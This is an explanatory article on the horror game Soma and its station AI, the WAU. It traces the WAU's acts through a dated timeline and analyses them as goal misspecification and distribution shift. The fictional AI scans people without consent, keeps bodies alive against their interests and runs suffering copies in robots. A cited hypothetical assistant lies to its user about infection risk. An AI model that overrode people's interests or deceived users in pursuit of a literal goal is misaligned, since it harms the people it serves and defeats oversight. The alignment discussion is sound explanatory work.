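# Soma and the WAU: a game about a machine told to preserve human life

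## What is Soma, and what happens in it?

Soma is a science-fiction horror game by Frictional Games, a Swedish studio that has made horror games since 2006 and is best known for *Amnesia: The Dark Descent*. Thomas Grip directed Soma and Mikael Hedberg wrote it. The player controls Simon Jarrett, a Toronto man who sits down for a brain scan in 2015 and wakes in 2104 in a ruined station at the bottom of the North Atlantic. A comet has killed everything on the surface. The last people on Earth lived in the station, which is called PATHOS-II. The artificial intelligence that runs it, the Warden Unit or WAU, is trying to preserve them by rebuilding their bodies and running copies of their minds in machines.

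*Sci-fi horror SOMA coming to PS4, from the creators of Amnesia* (Grip, 2013) announced the game after three years of secret work. It came out on 22 September 2015 for Windows, macOS, Linux and the PlayStation 4. An Xbox One version followed on 1 December 2017, with an optional "Safe Mode" in which the monsters still roam but cannot kill the player (GamingShogun, 2017). The Nintendo Switch version came out on 24 July 2025, according to the publisher's press release, *SOMA for Nintendo Switch Out On July 24th* (Abylight Studios, 2025). Time Extension's *SOMA* lists a Switch 2 edition for 23 July 2026.

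In PlayStation Blog's *Soma Brings Chilling Sci-fi to PS4 Today*, Grip recalled that he originally wanted to let players take part in philosophical thought experiments about consciousness, which he expected to be more powerful to experience in the first person than to read about. He added the horror because he and his colleagues noticed that people paid more attention to detail and took things more seriously once the game frightened them.

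### How it plays

The player sees through Simon's eyes and has no weapon. The game also has no inventory, crafting or levelling up, as Quarter to Three's *Soma looks through a porthole, darkly* (2016) notes with approval. When a monster comes near, the player hides, sneaks past it or runs. The player spends the rest of the time exploring, working the station's machinery and finding out what happened there.

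Much of that last part is reading and listening. The crew left emails, notes and audio logs all over PATHOS-II, and Simon can also play back the last moments of the dead from the black boxes implanted in their heads. Grip said in PC Gamer's *Soma first-look* that players should be able to think about why a log or note lies where it does. A player who ignores all of it can still follow Simon's story but will learn little about the WAU.

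Simon occasionally has to decide whether somebody lives, or whether a machine with somebody's mind in it keeps running. In one scene he needs a part from a robot that wanders the seabed chatting happily to itself, and he has to destroy the robot to get it. The reviewer at bit-tech had expected more of these choices and saw no effect on the plot. The game also has no moral score. Game Developer found no "bad guy" points and no achievement for being kind or awful. The game therefore gives no official verdict on its hardest decision, whether to destroy the WAU. Grip told the magazine that he thought people who see something troubling tend to move on quickly. He ​included the choices to stop players from doing so, not to make the story branch.

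### The station and its technology

PATHOS-II began in the 2060s as a thermal mining operation and later turned to launching satellites with the Omega Space Gun, an electromagnetic gun that fires small payloads into orbit. Its sites are named after Greek letters. Upsilon is a geothermal power plant, and Theta is where most of the crew gathered after the comet. Omicron, which has laboratories, is near the edge of the abyss. Tau, Phi and Alpha are in the abyss itself. Phi is the site of the gun, and Alpha is a secret site that houses the core of the WAU.

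Carthage Industries, one of the companies behind the station, built the WAU to oversee operations at every site. It is an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn and carry out almost any intellectual task that a person can. The problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend is called AI alignment. Frictional raised it shortly before the game's release in PlayStation Blog's *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* (2015), asking "how can we make sure that it behaves like we want it to?" The example there is a self-driving car. If programmed to save the largest number of lives, it may drive off a bridge and kill its passenger to spare four people in another car. If programmed to protect its passenger at all costs, it may run over pedestrians. Either instruction sounds reasonable, but in some situations following it would lead the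 car to do something its programmers would not have wanted.

The story also depends on some invented technology. In Soma, a brain scan is a stored copy of a person's mind, including their memories and personality, that can run in a robot, in a body fitted with a suitable chip or in a simulated world. After the scan, the original person carries on as before. Workers use pilot seats to control machinery remotely. After the comet, the WAU modified these seats to scan whoever sat in them. The workers did not know they were being scanned, but they complained of nausea and headaches.

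Structure gel is the station's repair material, a magnetic fluid that the WAU can control remotely. *Timeline of events in SOMA* (elaine_benes, 2015), a Reddit chronology compiled from the game's dated documents with other players' help, quotes a note on the gel by Lisa Cameron, a researcher at Omicron. Cameron found that the gel, once charged, keeps working for a while without a power source, and that it improves the connections in circuits. She also found that the WAU's changes to the gel ruined anything more complicated than simple machinery. The WAU has since used the gel on robots, fish and human beings.

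### From the scan to the comet

On 9 April 2015, a car crash kills Simon's friend Ashley Hall and leaves Simon with brain damage. On 2 May, David Munshi scans Simon's brain to devise a treatment by running simulations on the copy. But Simon dies on 1 June, having agreed to let Munshi keep the scan for research. He is Simon-1, the original human Simon.

The comet strikes on 12 January 2103. The crew of PATHOS-II survive under the sea, with nobody left to relieve them. In June, Catherine Chun, a systems engineer at Theta, takes apart a machine that the WAU has corrupted and discovers that it holds perfect copies of human minds in a simulated reality. She had been working on something similar with much cruder copies. She adopts the WAU's method, including its use of pilot seats, and starts the ARK project to build a satellite carrying a simulated world, where brain scans of the crew are meant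 to live on after the crew die.

Several of the people Catherine scans kill themselves soon afterwards. The first, Mark Sarang, had persuaded himself and then others that a person who dies at the moment of the scan will continue inside the ARK. After further deaths, the station's security chief, John Strohmeier, suspends the project for good. Catherine and four colleagues still take the ARK down into the abyss to launch it from Phi. There they argue about whether to risk destroying it in the attempt, and one of them, Ian Pedersen, hits Catherine on the head and kills her. He says he did not mean to. The others carry the ARK back to Tau, where nearly all of them die of hunger or illness. In January 2104 disaster also strikes Theta and Omicron, and by the spring hardly anyone on PATHOS-II is both alive and conscious.

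### Simon's journey

The player knows none of this at first. Simon sits down in Munshi's chair in Toronto, the screen goes dark, and he opens his eyes at Upsilon. The date is 9 May 2104, according to *Timeline of events in SOMA*. Judging from a computer log, the WAU has loaded the old scan into a chip and put the chip into the corpse of Imogen Reed, one of the station's engineers. The resulting Simon-2 has Simon-1's memories up to the scan and believes he is the same man.

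At Upsilon he meets robots that hold scans of the crew and believe themselves human. He also finds Amy Azzaro, a technician who had an accident while trying to leave. The WAU has grown her artificial lungs and fused her to the station, and she is the subject of the player's first decision about a human life. Over the radio, a woman named Catherine directs him to Lambda, where he finds a robot running the scan that Catherine took of herself. Simon then carries her chip in a hand-held tool and plugs it into consoles so that they can talk. She tells him about the ARK, and he agrees to help her launch it. Bullet Points Monthly's *A Difference in the End* (2024) describes Simon as dim and earnest but tenacious, and at odds with Catherine throughout.

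The ARK is at Tau, which is too deep for Simon's present body. He and Catherine go to Theta for a submarine, the DUNBAT, but the WAU has taken that over too. Somebody's scan is running in it and panics, and the submarine breaks loose and sinks. They go on to Omicron to look for a body that can stand the pressure. There they find a heavy deep-sea suit with the headless corpse of Raleigh Herber, a dispatcher, still inside. The WAU had overloaded all the Omicron staff's black boxes, including hers. Simon repairs the suit with structure gel, sits down in a pilot seat and lets Catherine transfer him.

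Simon wakes in the suit and hears his own voice from around the corner. Catherine has copied him, and Simon-2 is still in the seat. The Simon in the suit, Simon-3, had expected something like a brain transplant, but in the dialogue Kotaku Australia transcribed, Catherine replies that it would not work that way. The characters come to speak of a coin toss, as though a person being scanned had an even chance of waking up as the copy. The player must then decide whether to kill Simon-2 or leave him to wake up alone.

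Simon-3 rides a lift, the Climber, down into the abyss and walks to Tau among sea creatures that the WAU has altered. At Tau he finds Sarah Lindwall guarding the ARK. She is the last survivor of Catherine's team and, as far as she and Simon know, the last living human. She asks him to switch off the medical machinery that keeps her alive, and the player can do so or refuse.

On the way to Phi with the ARK, Simon has to pass through Alpha. Since Omicron he has been hearing from Johan Ross, the AI psychologist who studied the WAU for Carthage. Ross had come up from the abyss in December dead or close to it, and the WAU rebuilt him with gel. He wants the WAU destroyed, and he tells Simon that the gel in the deep-sea suit is a special batch that Herber had meant to poison it with. Simon only has to put his arm into the core. If he does, Ross then tries to kill him so that the WAU can't learn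 from Simon's immunity to the poison. If he refuses, Ross tries to force him and fails, according to SOMA Wiki. A giant sea creature kills Ross, Simon escapes, and the launch goes ahead whichever way the player chose.

On 11 May, two days after Simon-2 woke at Upsilon, Simon-3 loads the ARK into the gun at Phi and sits in the pilot seat. The scans finish copying just before the gun fires, but he finds himself still in the seat. "You lost the coin toss," Catherine tells him. "We both did." He shouts at her, she shouts back, her chip burns out, and he is left alone in the dark.

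After the credits, Simon-4, the copy on the ARK, wakes in a sunlit landscape and meets the ARK's copy of Catherine, who is as pleased as he is. Neither knows what happened to the Simon and Catherine at Phi. The last shot shows the ARK from outside, a small satellite drifting away from a burnt planet.

### How anyone knows what the WAU is for

The WAU never speaks during these events, and Simon gets no explanation or threat from it. Kotaku Australia's *Some players are rooting for the bad guy as humanity's last hope* contrasts it with SHODAN and GLaDOS, the talkative machine villains of earlier games. One crew member, Terry Akers, did hear the WAU tell him that he didn't need his eyes, but he is an unreliable witness. He had been alone at Delta for months, swallowing structure gel, and he later tore his eyes out.

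The WAU's aims therefore have to be inferred from its acts and from what the crew wrote about it, and the crew's writings have flaws. Some of the dates clash. Crew member Guy Konrad is scanned on 2 September 2103 and kills himself immediately afterwards, yet other documents date the suicide to 7 October. The player who wrote the LP Archive guide attributes this to a mistake by the game's writers. More seriously, the people who watched the WAU most closely disagreed about what they were watching. Ross wrote that it was trying to help, "just like the protocol demands", and credited it with a heightened awareness. The fans who edit SOMA Wiki hold that it cannot think at all. Claudia Eames, the manager of Omicron, concluded that the WAU had used the gel to make all the deformed animals and robots, but she could not tell whether the cause was "bad code or a carefully programmed mercy killing".

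## What does the WAU do, and in what order?

By the time the comet struck, the people responsible for the WAU had given up most of their means of controlling it. The game's documents show how they did so and can be used to date much of what the WAU did afterwards. Two players have put these documents in order, one in *Timeline of events in SOMA* and the other in Let's Play Archive's *Introduction*, which accompanies a recorded playthrough. Both mix quotation with guesswork, so the crew's own words are more reliable where the two disagree.

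### How people lost control of the WAU

Everybody on PATHOS-II knew that the WAU existed, but according to SOMA Wiki, only three people knew where it was: Ross at Alpha, Julia Dahl at Omicron and Mark Sarang at Theta. All three worked directly for Carthage and hid this from their colleagues. On 7 April 2102 (7 March in the wiki's version), the company's supervisory board wrote to congratulate Sarang on making the WAU "a station-wide presence". The board insisted that Ross be able to "steer and study" it without interference, and suggested that Sarang contact Dahl if he needed to "forcefully eliminate any opposition". Let's Play Archive takes this to mean that Dahl had orders to kill saboteurs.

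Some time before the comet, Ross said in an audio log that he had persuaded Heather Wolchezk, a site service engineer, to turn off all external control systems, though he did not list them. He said this made the WAU "our de facto caretaker" and that it was so far "exceeding expectations". One of the *SOMA Short Stories*, from the game's official website, shows how such a handover affected one engineer. Baxter Rogers used to decide how to channel volcanic heat through the Upsilon power plant, until Wolchezk gave that responsibility to the WAU and left him with maintenance. Rogers thinks of this as recent when he goes for his ARK scan in August 2103, so Wolchezk may have gone on handing over work after the comet.

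One way to control the WAU probably remained. SOMA Wiki describes the WAU's core as a sphere of engineered organic matter, surrounded by three large needles that can inject it to alter its biological code. A workstation in the same room controls the needles. In practice this left control of the WAU to Ross, whose employer had told his two fellow agents to keep everyone else away from him.

Dahl took that duty seriously. On 13 September 2103 the staff of Tau tried to leave the abyss for Omicron, and she went down in the Climber with an engineer, Alan Waldeck, to meet them. In her official report she described waiting for 140 minutes, setting off on foot, finding a man almost cut in two and hearing his colleagues die over the radio. But in her notes for Carthage she wrote that, with some luck, Ross had got back to Tau and could continue his work at Alpha, so she had decided to report the evacuation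 as a complete failure and discourage Theta from trying another. Claudia Eames, the manager of Omicron, then kept the Climber at the top. At least five people, including Ross, were alive at Tau with almost nothing to eat, but their colleagues above believed they were dead.

Let's Play Archive explains the lie as an effort to keep the peace among the remaining crew. Dahl herself said she wanted Ross "left alone to work with the WAU". But Ross was trying to escape the project, and wrote in his log that the evacuation had been "an excuse to leave Alpha and abandon the WAU".

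### From the comet to the Vivarium

The comet hit at about 05:13 on 12 January 2103. A few days later Ross recorded that the WAU had dropped into "a low energy state". It kept the climate and life support going, but it was also "simplifying the pattern" and "redefining its protocol". This is the game's closest record of the change in the WAU's behaviour, and Ross quoted neither the old protocol nor the new one. SOMA Wiki says that preserving humanity became the WAU's primary protocol after the impact, but this is an inference. In a later, undated log Ross wrote that the WAU was trying to save its creators as the protocol demanded, which could equally mean that it had this duty from the start and had dropped others. The word "simplifying" fits this second reading slightly better.

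The scans began within a week. On 19 January Carl Semken, who operated remote machinery at Upsilon, repaired a heat shield from a pilot seat and felt unusually nauseous afterwards. Diagnostics showed an unexplained electromagnetic spike around the helmet. Later his colleague Gavin Finley was unconscious for 30 hours after steering a group of robots, and Jane Adams, who was in charge of Upsilon, banned the seats. Nobody mentions scanning in the logs from those weeks. Catherine only worked out in June that the scans had happened, but Semken's case supports her. Simon meets a robot at Upsilon with Semken's mind in it. Semken had died in early May, two months before Catherine scanned anyone for the ARK, so the WAU must have got his scan some other way.

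By late April, copies of the crew were running in machines all over Upsilon. In *A Beast Like Any Other*, another of the *SOMA Short Stories*, the crew prepare to evacuate while about a hundred rogue machines roam the plant, fighting each other and screaming in the voices of people the crew know. The WAU seems to have been putting minds into whatever hardware it could reach, whether or not a person could bear to live in it.

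One robot in the story copes well. It believes it is Gavin Finley, and it helps a technician, Louise Meuron, reach a bank of emergency batteries by forcing a door open and disabling a robot the size of a bear. When the two return to the others, the robot sees the real Finley among them, and Semken pulls out the cord that keeps it running. So within four months of the comet the WAU had produced a copy that was sane, friendly and useful, at least until it learned what it was.

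The WAU was changing the structure gel over the same months. On 9 March an unknown entity requested temporary access to Omicron's computer, using a command with the letters "WAU" in it. Lisa Cameron wrote two notes on the altered gel, on 23 and 25 March. She thought the crew could still use it to their advantage if they "uncalibrated" it, meaning removed the WAU's instructions. SOMA Wiki's *Structure Gel* explains that the gel can carry coded instructions for a particular job. The WAU had changed these instructions but not the material, which explains why the Omicron papers describe altered gel even though another researcher, Paula Lansky, found in December that the gel had no new properties and blamed the WAU that controlled it.

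The crew at Omicron ran two experiments that show what the instructions could do to an animal. On 7 May 2103 Jacob Halperin applied gel to a dead mouse, which then seemed to come alive, and put it in with a living one. The revived mouse was apathetic at first, but after 15 minutes it attacked and killed the other. Half an hour later it stopped moving, its body solid with hardened gel. On 9 July Halperin tried again with uncalibrated gel that Eames had produced, and used electromagnets to keep a weak current running through the animal so that the gel would not set. This mouse behaved like a sleepwalker, and he could control it to some extent. Six months later the WAU was using electromagnetic fields to work on the gel in a dead man's body, though nothing in the logs indicates that it got the idea from Halperin.

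By then the WAU had probably rebuilt a living person. Semken and Amy Azzaro stayed behind at Upsilon after 28 April to automate the plant. A robot killed Semken, and Amy had her accident as she tried to reach Theta alone. The documents do not show when she got her artificial lungs, but she could hardly have lived long without them. If the WAU grew them right after the accident, she had been attached to the station for a year by the time Simon found her.

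An entry in Upsilon's computer for 9 May 2103 is harder to interpret. A user whose name was a number tried to start "WAU setup A.41iu" on the pilot seat where Simon-2 would later wake, but the system blocked it because the program was unreliable. *Timeline of events in SOMA* reads this as a first attempt to create someone like Simon-2, exactly a year before the attempt that worked, but the entry doesn't explain what the setup was for. It also says Upsilon was on emergency power with 13 days left, whereas the counter Simon sees when he restarts the plant puts the shutdown in December. Perhaps the power had failed for a time after Semken's death. But if the game's writers mistyped the year, the blocked setup and the successful attempt happened on the same day.

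The WAU's most accomplished work turned up in June 2103. Peter Strasky, the dispatcher at Theta, had found a corrupted machine on a salvage trip, and Imogen Reed tested it on 6 June. It scanned her and started a simulation of the room with a copy of her inside, and Reed quickly ordered the others to shut it down. Catherine thought it looked almost like a trap for scientists. She called it the Vivarium and took it apart eight days later.

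Catherine's own prototype, the Artificial Reality Capsule, could hold only compressed models, which she described as "flat" people. Otherwise the two machines were so similar that she concluded the WAU had imitated hers. She then imitated the WAU's machine, and by 22 June she had successfully tested its scanning method, although she did not fully understand how it worked. She had begun a simulated world without the stolen scans, and the WAU's method gave her a way to put whole people in it. Tampere University's *The Ending of SOMA* instead credits the scans with inspiring the ARK.

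The Vivarium avoided the main problem with the robots because a copy inside it had a body and surroundings that matched its memories. But the WAU kept loading scans into robots afterwards, and nobody on the station worked out why.

### Did the crew's suicides set it off?

Kotaku Australia's article on players who side with the WAU gives a different order of events. In its account, the crew start scanning themselves for the ARK, and some of them, disturbed by the thought of having a copy, kill themselves. The WAU notices, and only then starts preserving humanity by any means, first by stealing scans from the ARK.

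The dates rule this out. Catherine made the first ARK scan, of herself, on 4 July 2103, and on 12 July Sarang became the first of the crew to kill himself after a scan. By then the WAU had been taking scans for nearly six months. Cameron had described the altered gel in March, the robots at Upsilon had been screaming in human voices in April, and Catherine had dissected the Vivarium in June.

The WAU later took scans made for the ARK, as Kotaku Australia says. According to Let's Play Archive, the Catherine Simon meets at Lambda runs on the scan she made of herself on 4 July. A robot outside Theta with the mind of Robin Bass believes it is on the ARK and cannot understand why nobody else is there. The copy probably came from Bass's session with Catherine, since she would otherwise have little reason to expect to wake on the ARK.

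A player called 1minus1is0 (2015), whom the article quotes, claimed more narrowly in the forum thread *MASSIVE PLOT SPOILER DISCUSSION* that the suicides alarm the WAU and it tries to stop the people at Theta from killing themselves. That could be true, since most of Theta's crew ended up in comas. But the last suicide after a scan was Guy Konrad's, in September or October, the assault on Theta came in January, and no log connects the two.

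### The sea creatures and the sleepers at Theta

The creatures in the abyss harmed the people the WAU was supposed to preserve. Ross wrote in his log of the failed evacuation that monsters "facilitated" by the WAU had swarmed the group and driven it back to Tau. The SOMA Wiki says that the animals changed because they swallowed structure gel, and that they act under the WAU's influence. 1minus1is0 thinks the WAU does not control the monsters directly. The deaths on the way to the Climber fit that view better, because if the WAU was trying to keep people alive and could command the animals, it would have had good reason to call them off.

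Ross noted that the WAU's gel was bursting through pipes and walls all over the station. He assumed that this was intentional, but he did not know what the WAU could gain from it.

On 11 January 2104 a gel leak at Theta let the WAU take over the submarine DUNBAT. A worse threat to Theta was coming from Delta. Management had moved Delta's crew to Theta the previous August, but Terry Akers refused to go after learning that he would no longer be a leader there. He stayed alone, eating gel and playing chess against the computer, and won his thousandth game on 13 January. Two days later he called Strasky to say that he had changed his mind and wanted to be picked up.

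Strasky sent a team of divers working nearby. Akers attacked them at Delta and injected them with structure gel. One of them, Shawn Evans, bled to death, and his black box recorded him saying that he might have made it worse by pulling away. Maggie Komorebi died at the radio while trying to warn Theta. Akers left in their zeppelin, and in a message to the WAU he said he planned to "tuck them in" at Theta and "watch them sleep".

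Akers arrived unconscious on 16 January. Nadine Masters, the station's doctor, was typing her report on him when he overpowered her. Her body was still breathing at the desk, connected to the WAU's growths, when Simon came through months later. Akers then went after the rest of the crew with the help of the Proxies, people the gel had changed. They put many of their victims into comas in what SOMA Wiki calls mind coral. Let's Play Archive lists the security chief, John Strohmeier, among those in comas. Brandon Wan killed himself to avoid capture. Five others escaped and headed for Omicron, but nobody there answered the door, and all five died on the seabed.

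When a Proxy catches Simon-2 at Theta, he is briefly back in his old life with Ashley, which may be what the sleep is like. A player called humanoid suggested in the forum thread that the sleepers live in similar artificial worlds, built from their own memories. If so, the WAU was now doing for living people roughly what the Vivarium did for copies. That would be an improvement on the robots, but it depended on a man who had been swallowing gel for weeks and killed or mortally wounded several people on the way.

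It is unclear whether the WAU sent Akers. In Let's Play Archive's account, Akers believes the WAU gave him a mission, and Masters speculates that he might be under remote control. 1minus1is0 argued that the WAU never ordered him to kill anyone. In that account, Akers learned through his connection that the WAU could link living people into a network, and he made a religion of it. His message shows that he wanted to put the crew to sleep and was talking to the WAU about it, and he had earlier heard it speak to him during a psychotic episode, but this doesn't establish that it gave him an order.

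### Ross's body and the deaths at Omicron

Omicron was silent when the people from Theta arrived because its staff were dead or dying. The events there began with Ross, who left Tau on 26 December 2103 with a colleague, Steve Glasser, to catch the Climber and warn Dahl and Sarang that the WAU was out of control. Ross did not know that Sarang had been dead since July. A sea creature killed Glasser on the way. The Climber's computer recorded that it came up empty, but Dahl wrote that her colleagues had found Ross dead on board. They put his body in a containment chamber and studied it.

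According to Dahl, the WAU was then "making a big buzz" about Ross's death and overloading the site's systems, including the black boxes in people's heads. The staff had headaches and could not sleep, and some were bleeding from the nose and eyes. Dahl supposed that the WAU was trying to free Ross and would not have been surprised if the body had got up and left. On 15 January 2104 Cameron wrote that the WAU was "definitely repairing" the corpse. Radiation seemed to be directing the gel inside it, and the WAU was consuming the glass tube that held the body.

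The next day the black boxes of the Omicron staff exploded. Dahl was recording a log about Raleigh Herber, the dispatcher, who had been asking about Alpha and meant to go there. Dahl's box exploded just after she admitted that she couldn't bring herself to stop Herber. Herber died in her deep-sea suit as she prepared to take the poisoned gel to the WAU.

Let's Play Archive states as fact that the WAU detonated the boxes to stop Herber. The timing supports this, as does Ross's remark to Simon that Herber was going to take care of it, "but the WAU shrieked". But Ross says this while trying to persuade Simon to finish Herber's errand, and a shriek is not necessarily an attack.

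There is a good case that it was an accident. The headaches had begun more than two weeks earlier, before Herber had any plan. Before the explosion, a man called her for painkillers because his head felt about to burst. He said Cameron thought the ringing would settle in a few hours, once "JR" reached 100 per cent. *Timeline of events in SOMA* identifies the caller as Strasky and JR as Johan Ross. Let's Play Archive mentions a worker from a building near Omicron who complained to Herber of tinnitus, possibly in the same call. If Cameron was right, the repair was nearly complete when the boxes failed. The boxes were sensitive to this kind of interference. In *SOMA Short Stories*, Rogers has heard that Catherine's scanning makes them vibrate and gives people headaches.

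A Carthage "failsafe" might also have caused the deaths, though no document connects the two. A computer entry from 2098 shows that Wolchezk enabled an update to Omicron's black boxes that included the failsafe, but doesn't state its purpose. Carthage was prepared to eliminate opposition and might have wanted a way to kill people through their implants, but one of the victims was Dahl, the company's own agent.

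SOMA Wiki doesn't settle whether the WAU meant to kill the staff. 1minus1is0 first insisted that it killed them deliberately because it had no choice, but allowed a day later that trying to revive Ross might have killed them by accident. An accident would explain the long build-up of symptoms and why the explosion killed people who had nothing to do with Herber's plan, but it would have to be a coincidence that the boxes failed just as she was leaving. An accident still seems more likely, in which case the WAU killed the staff of a whole site while trying to revive one man. It did revive Ross, who kept his memory and his will and still wanted the WAU destroyed.

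### Simon-2

The WAU was still using its cruder methods in the spring of 2104. On 11 April a user whose name contained "WAU" accessed a deep-sea suit, and the next day Jin Yoshida put it on and became the monster that stalks Simon at Tau. *Timeline of events in SOMA* places the suit at Omicron, but this must be a mistake, because the same suit appears in Tau's records in November and January. Two more men, Nicolai Ivashkin and Vic Auclair, lay in beds at Tau. The WAU had revived them after their deaths, but they never woke.

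On 9 May the WAU loaded Simon's scan at Upsilon. SOMA Wiki gives the same date, but its footnote dates the computer log to 9 March. It is not clear how Imogen Reed's body got into the pilot seat. *Transmissions*, a web series made to promote the game, partly explains it. Reed shuts down the plant in December to kill the WAU and suffocates when the ventilation stops. But according to Let's Play Archive, the series is only "inspired" by the game and may not count as part of its story. Players in the forum thread noticed a dead robot at the foot of the seat and a trail of blood leading to it, and one suggested that the WAU had used the robot as its hands.

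While Simon-2 is being made, a string of words scrolls across the seat. "RESTORE" recurs among the names Simon, Reed and David and words such as "LIFE", "SOUL", "DEAD" and "TRAUMA". A player, 1minus1is0, interpreted the string as a program that tries to restore Simon's life, fails, and tries again until it can switch him on. The player had to infer how the words connect, but the words themselves do suggest that the WAU was trying to restore somebody, and that this involved Reed as well as Simon.

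From this the same player concluded that the WAU had been working by trial and error and that Simon-2 was its first success. An abandoned design document, which another player quoted in the thread, shows that Frictional had considered something similar. Simon was to meet a robot made from a suit, much like himself, that believed it was human but was confused, traumatised and barely responsive. The finished game does not include the scene. There is little dated evidence for steady progress, and it is mainly a refused command from May 2103 whose purpose nobody knows. The robot that thought it was Finley had been just as lucid a year before Simon, and the Vivarium had held complete minds since June 2103. The WAU does seem to have got the body right with Simon-2. The Finley robot stopped believing it was Finley when it saw the man it had come from, whereas Simon-2 has human limbs and the original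 Simon has been dead for 89 years.

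## What kind of AI failure is the WAU?

The WAU behaves most like a system whose makers stated its goal badly, a flaw that did no visible harm until the comet struck. Nobody can be certain, because no document in the game quotes the WAU's instructions. An AI that drew the wrong lesson from good instructions, or one with a sound goal but too little skill, might have done many of the same things. The difference matters in judging whether the WAU deserved more time, because practice would make it better at helping people only if its goal was sound. Otherwise, it would get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

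*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes between what designers wish for, the objective they build into a system, and the objective that best describes how it behaves. The crew of PATHOS-II recorded plenty about the WAU's behaviour but nothing about what Carthage wished for. Little is known about the objective Carthage built in beyond Ross's remark that the WAU was trying to save its creators as the protocol demanded. Any diagnosis therefore has to work backwards from what the WAU did.

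### A goal with something missing

A misspecified goal is one that a system can fully achieve while defeating its makers' purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how an AI can be trained on an objective that fails to capture its makers' intentions or values, and then do harm by pursuing it. Often this happens because the makers left something out of the objective.

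The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme form of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes the book's definition, in which the AI satisfies its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal".

A commentary on the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes Bostrom's main example. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile. They imagine it telling jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. The programmers don't foresee these solutions because human habits of thought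 filter them out, and the AI may have no such filters.

An instruction to preserve human life can be treated the same way. The WAU grew lungs for Amy Azzaro and fused her to the station. Nadine Masters's body kept breathing at her desk for months, attached to the WAU's growths. At Tau, two men the WAU had revived lay in bed and never woke. All of them count as preserved if the instruction requires only that they be alive. Grip told Kotaku Australia that the WAU had settled for people who were "breathing and thinking".

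The WAU's treatment of the copies fits this diagnosis too. The player 1minus1is0 from the forum thread, whom Kotaku Australia quotes as 1-1is0, argued that the WAU never shuts down a running copy unless it has no choice, however insane or crippled the copy is, and that it treats every copy as a separate person. This is an inference, and "never" may be too strong, but it would explain why the WAU left robots running at Upsilon while they screamed.

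An undated log by Ross, reproduced in *Timeline of events in SOMA*, is the best evidence in the game that the WAU's goal was misspecified. Ross asked, "Where is the line drawn for what is human and what is not?" He wondered whether walking corpses would be good enough, or a group of machines that thought they were human. He had studied the WAU for years and knew its protocol, so he would hardly have needed to ask if the protocol had contained an answer.

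Wolf-Brenner thinks the idea of perverse instantiation puts the blame in the wrong place. If a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese, the person who made it has not violated anyone's intentions. An AI likewise has only the information its makers put into the goal. Wolf-Brenner also points out that people use AI because it finds solutions they would not have thought of. Nobody called it a malfunction when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move its makers had not foreseen.

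Nobody asked the WAU to build the Vivarium, a machine that scanned people and put the copies in a simulated room, but Catherine admired its method enough to build the ARK on it. A solution can therefore surprise everyone without being a failure. The robots at Upsilon were a failure because of what it was like to be one of them.

A common objection to Bostrom's examples is that a really intelligent machine would know what its makers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on the book, gives the standard reply that the machine would know, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what its programmers meant. IEET mentions a critic, Richard Loosemore, who replied that this assumes a style of AI that developers don't have to adopt. Carthage could have built the WAU to ask people what they wanted, but nobody on the station recorded it asking.

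The deaths are harder to reconcile with a goal of preserving life, even a crude one. 1-1is0 suggested that the WAU did not completely lose people who died, because it had plenty of backups. But *Timeline of events in SOMA* lists seven people who were still waiting for an ARK scan when Strohmeier stopped the project. Three of them, Shawn Evans, Jane Adams and Aashish Shankar, seem to have died in Akers's attacks. Unless the WAU had scanned them in a pilot seat, it lost them completely. These deaths count against the diagnosis only if the WAU wanted Akers to kill, which is doubtful.

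### What the comet changed

A distribution shift is a change in circumstances that takes a system outside the conditions its makers built or tested it for. Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary AI that schedules social events for a woman named Alice. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice likes to meet her friends in restaurants, so the AI learns to book restaurants. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, the AI tries to talk her into going out, and even lies to her about the risk of infection. The AI had learned before the pandemic, when booking restaurants and booking whatever Alice preferred gave the same result. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions, such as the absence of a major world war, stay fixed throughout any system's training.

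For the WAU, one of those conditions was a living world above the water. Until January 2103, an injured worker could leave PATHOS-II, and Carthage could send a replacement. Ross found then that the WAU was exceeding his expectations. Within days of the asteroid impact, he saw it changing its protocol. Eames later wrote of the deformed animals and robots that "it all started shortly after the asteroid killed the surface".

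An example with invented numbers shows how a flaw in the goal could have stayed hidden until then. Suppose the WAU's stated goal is to have as many human minds running as possible, but the intended goal is for people's lives to go well. Each option then has a count of the minds running and a value for how well people's lives go.

| Time | Option | Stated goal: minds running | Intended goal: how life goes |
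|---|---|---|---|
| Before the comet | Neglect an injured worker | 0 | 0 |
| Before the comet | Evacuate the worker | 1 | +10 |
| After the comet | Let the worker die | 0 | 0 |
| After the comet | Keep the worker alive with gel | 1 | −5 |
| After the comet | Keep the worker alive with gel and run a copy in a robot | 2 | −8 |

Before the comet, evacuation is the best option under both goals, so Carthage could have watched the WAU evacuate any number of workers without learning which goal it was pursuing. After the comet, nobody can be evacuated, and the two goals give opposite rankings of the three remaining options. Gel plus a robot copy is the best option under the stated goal and the worst under the intended one.

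The comet is only partly responsible for this result. The WAU's new powers were also needed to expose the flaw. If the WAU had been able to put copies in robots before the comet, gel plus a copy would have counted as 2 under its stated goal, and evacuation as 1. In the game, the two changes came close together. The first suspicious scan took place a week after the impact, and Cameron described the altered gel in March.

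A player who thinks that Amy Azzaro's life was worth living will object to the −5. If life on the gel is instead worth +2, and adding the robot copy still subtracts 3, then gel plus a copy comes to −1. Gel alone is now the best option under the intended goal, but gel plus a copy is still the best under the stated goal. A programmer might try to fix this by counting only one mind per person. Gel alone and gel plus a copy would then tie at 1, and the WAU would have no reason to prefer gel alone, the less cruel option. As with Bostrom's smiles, each correction fixes only the failure that somebody has already thought of.

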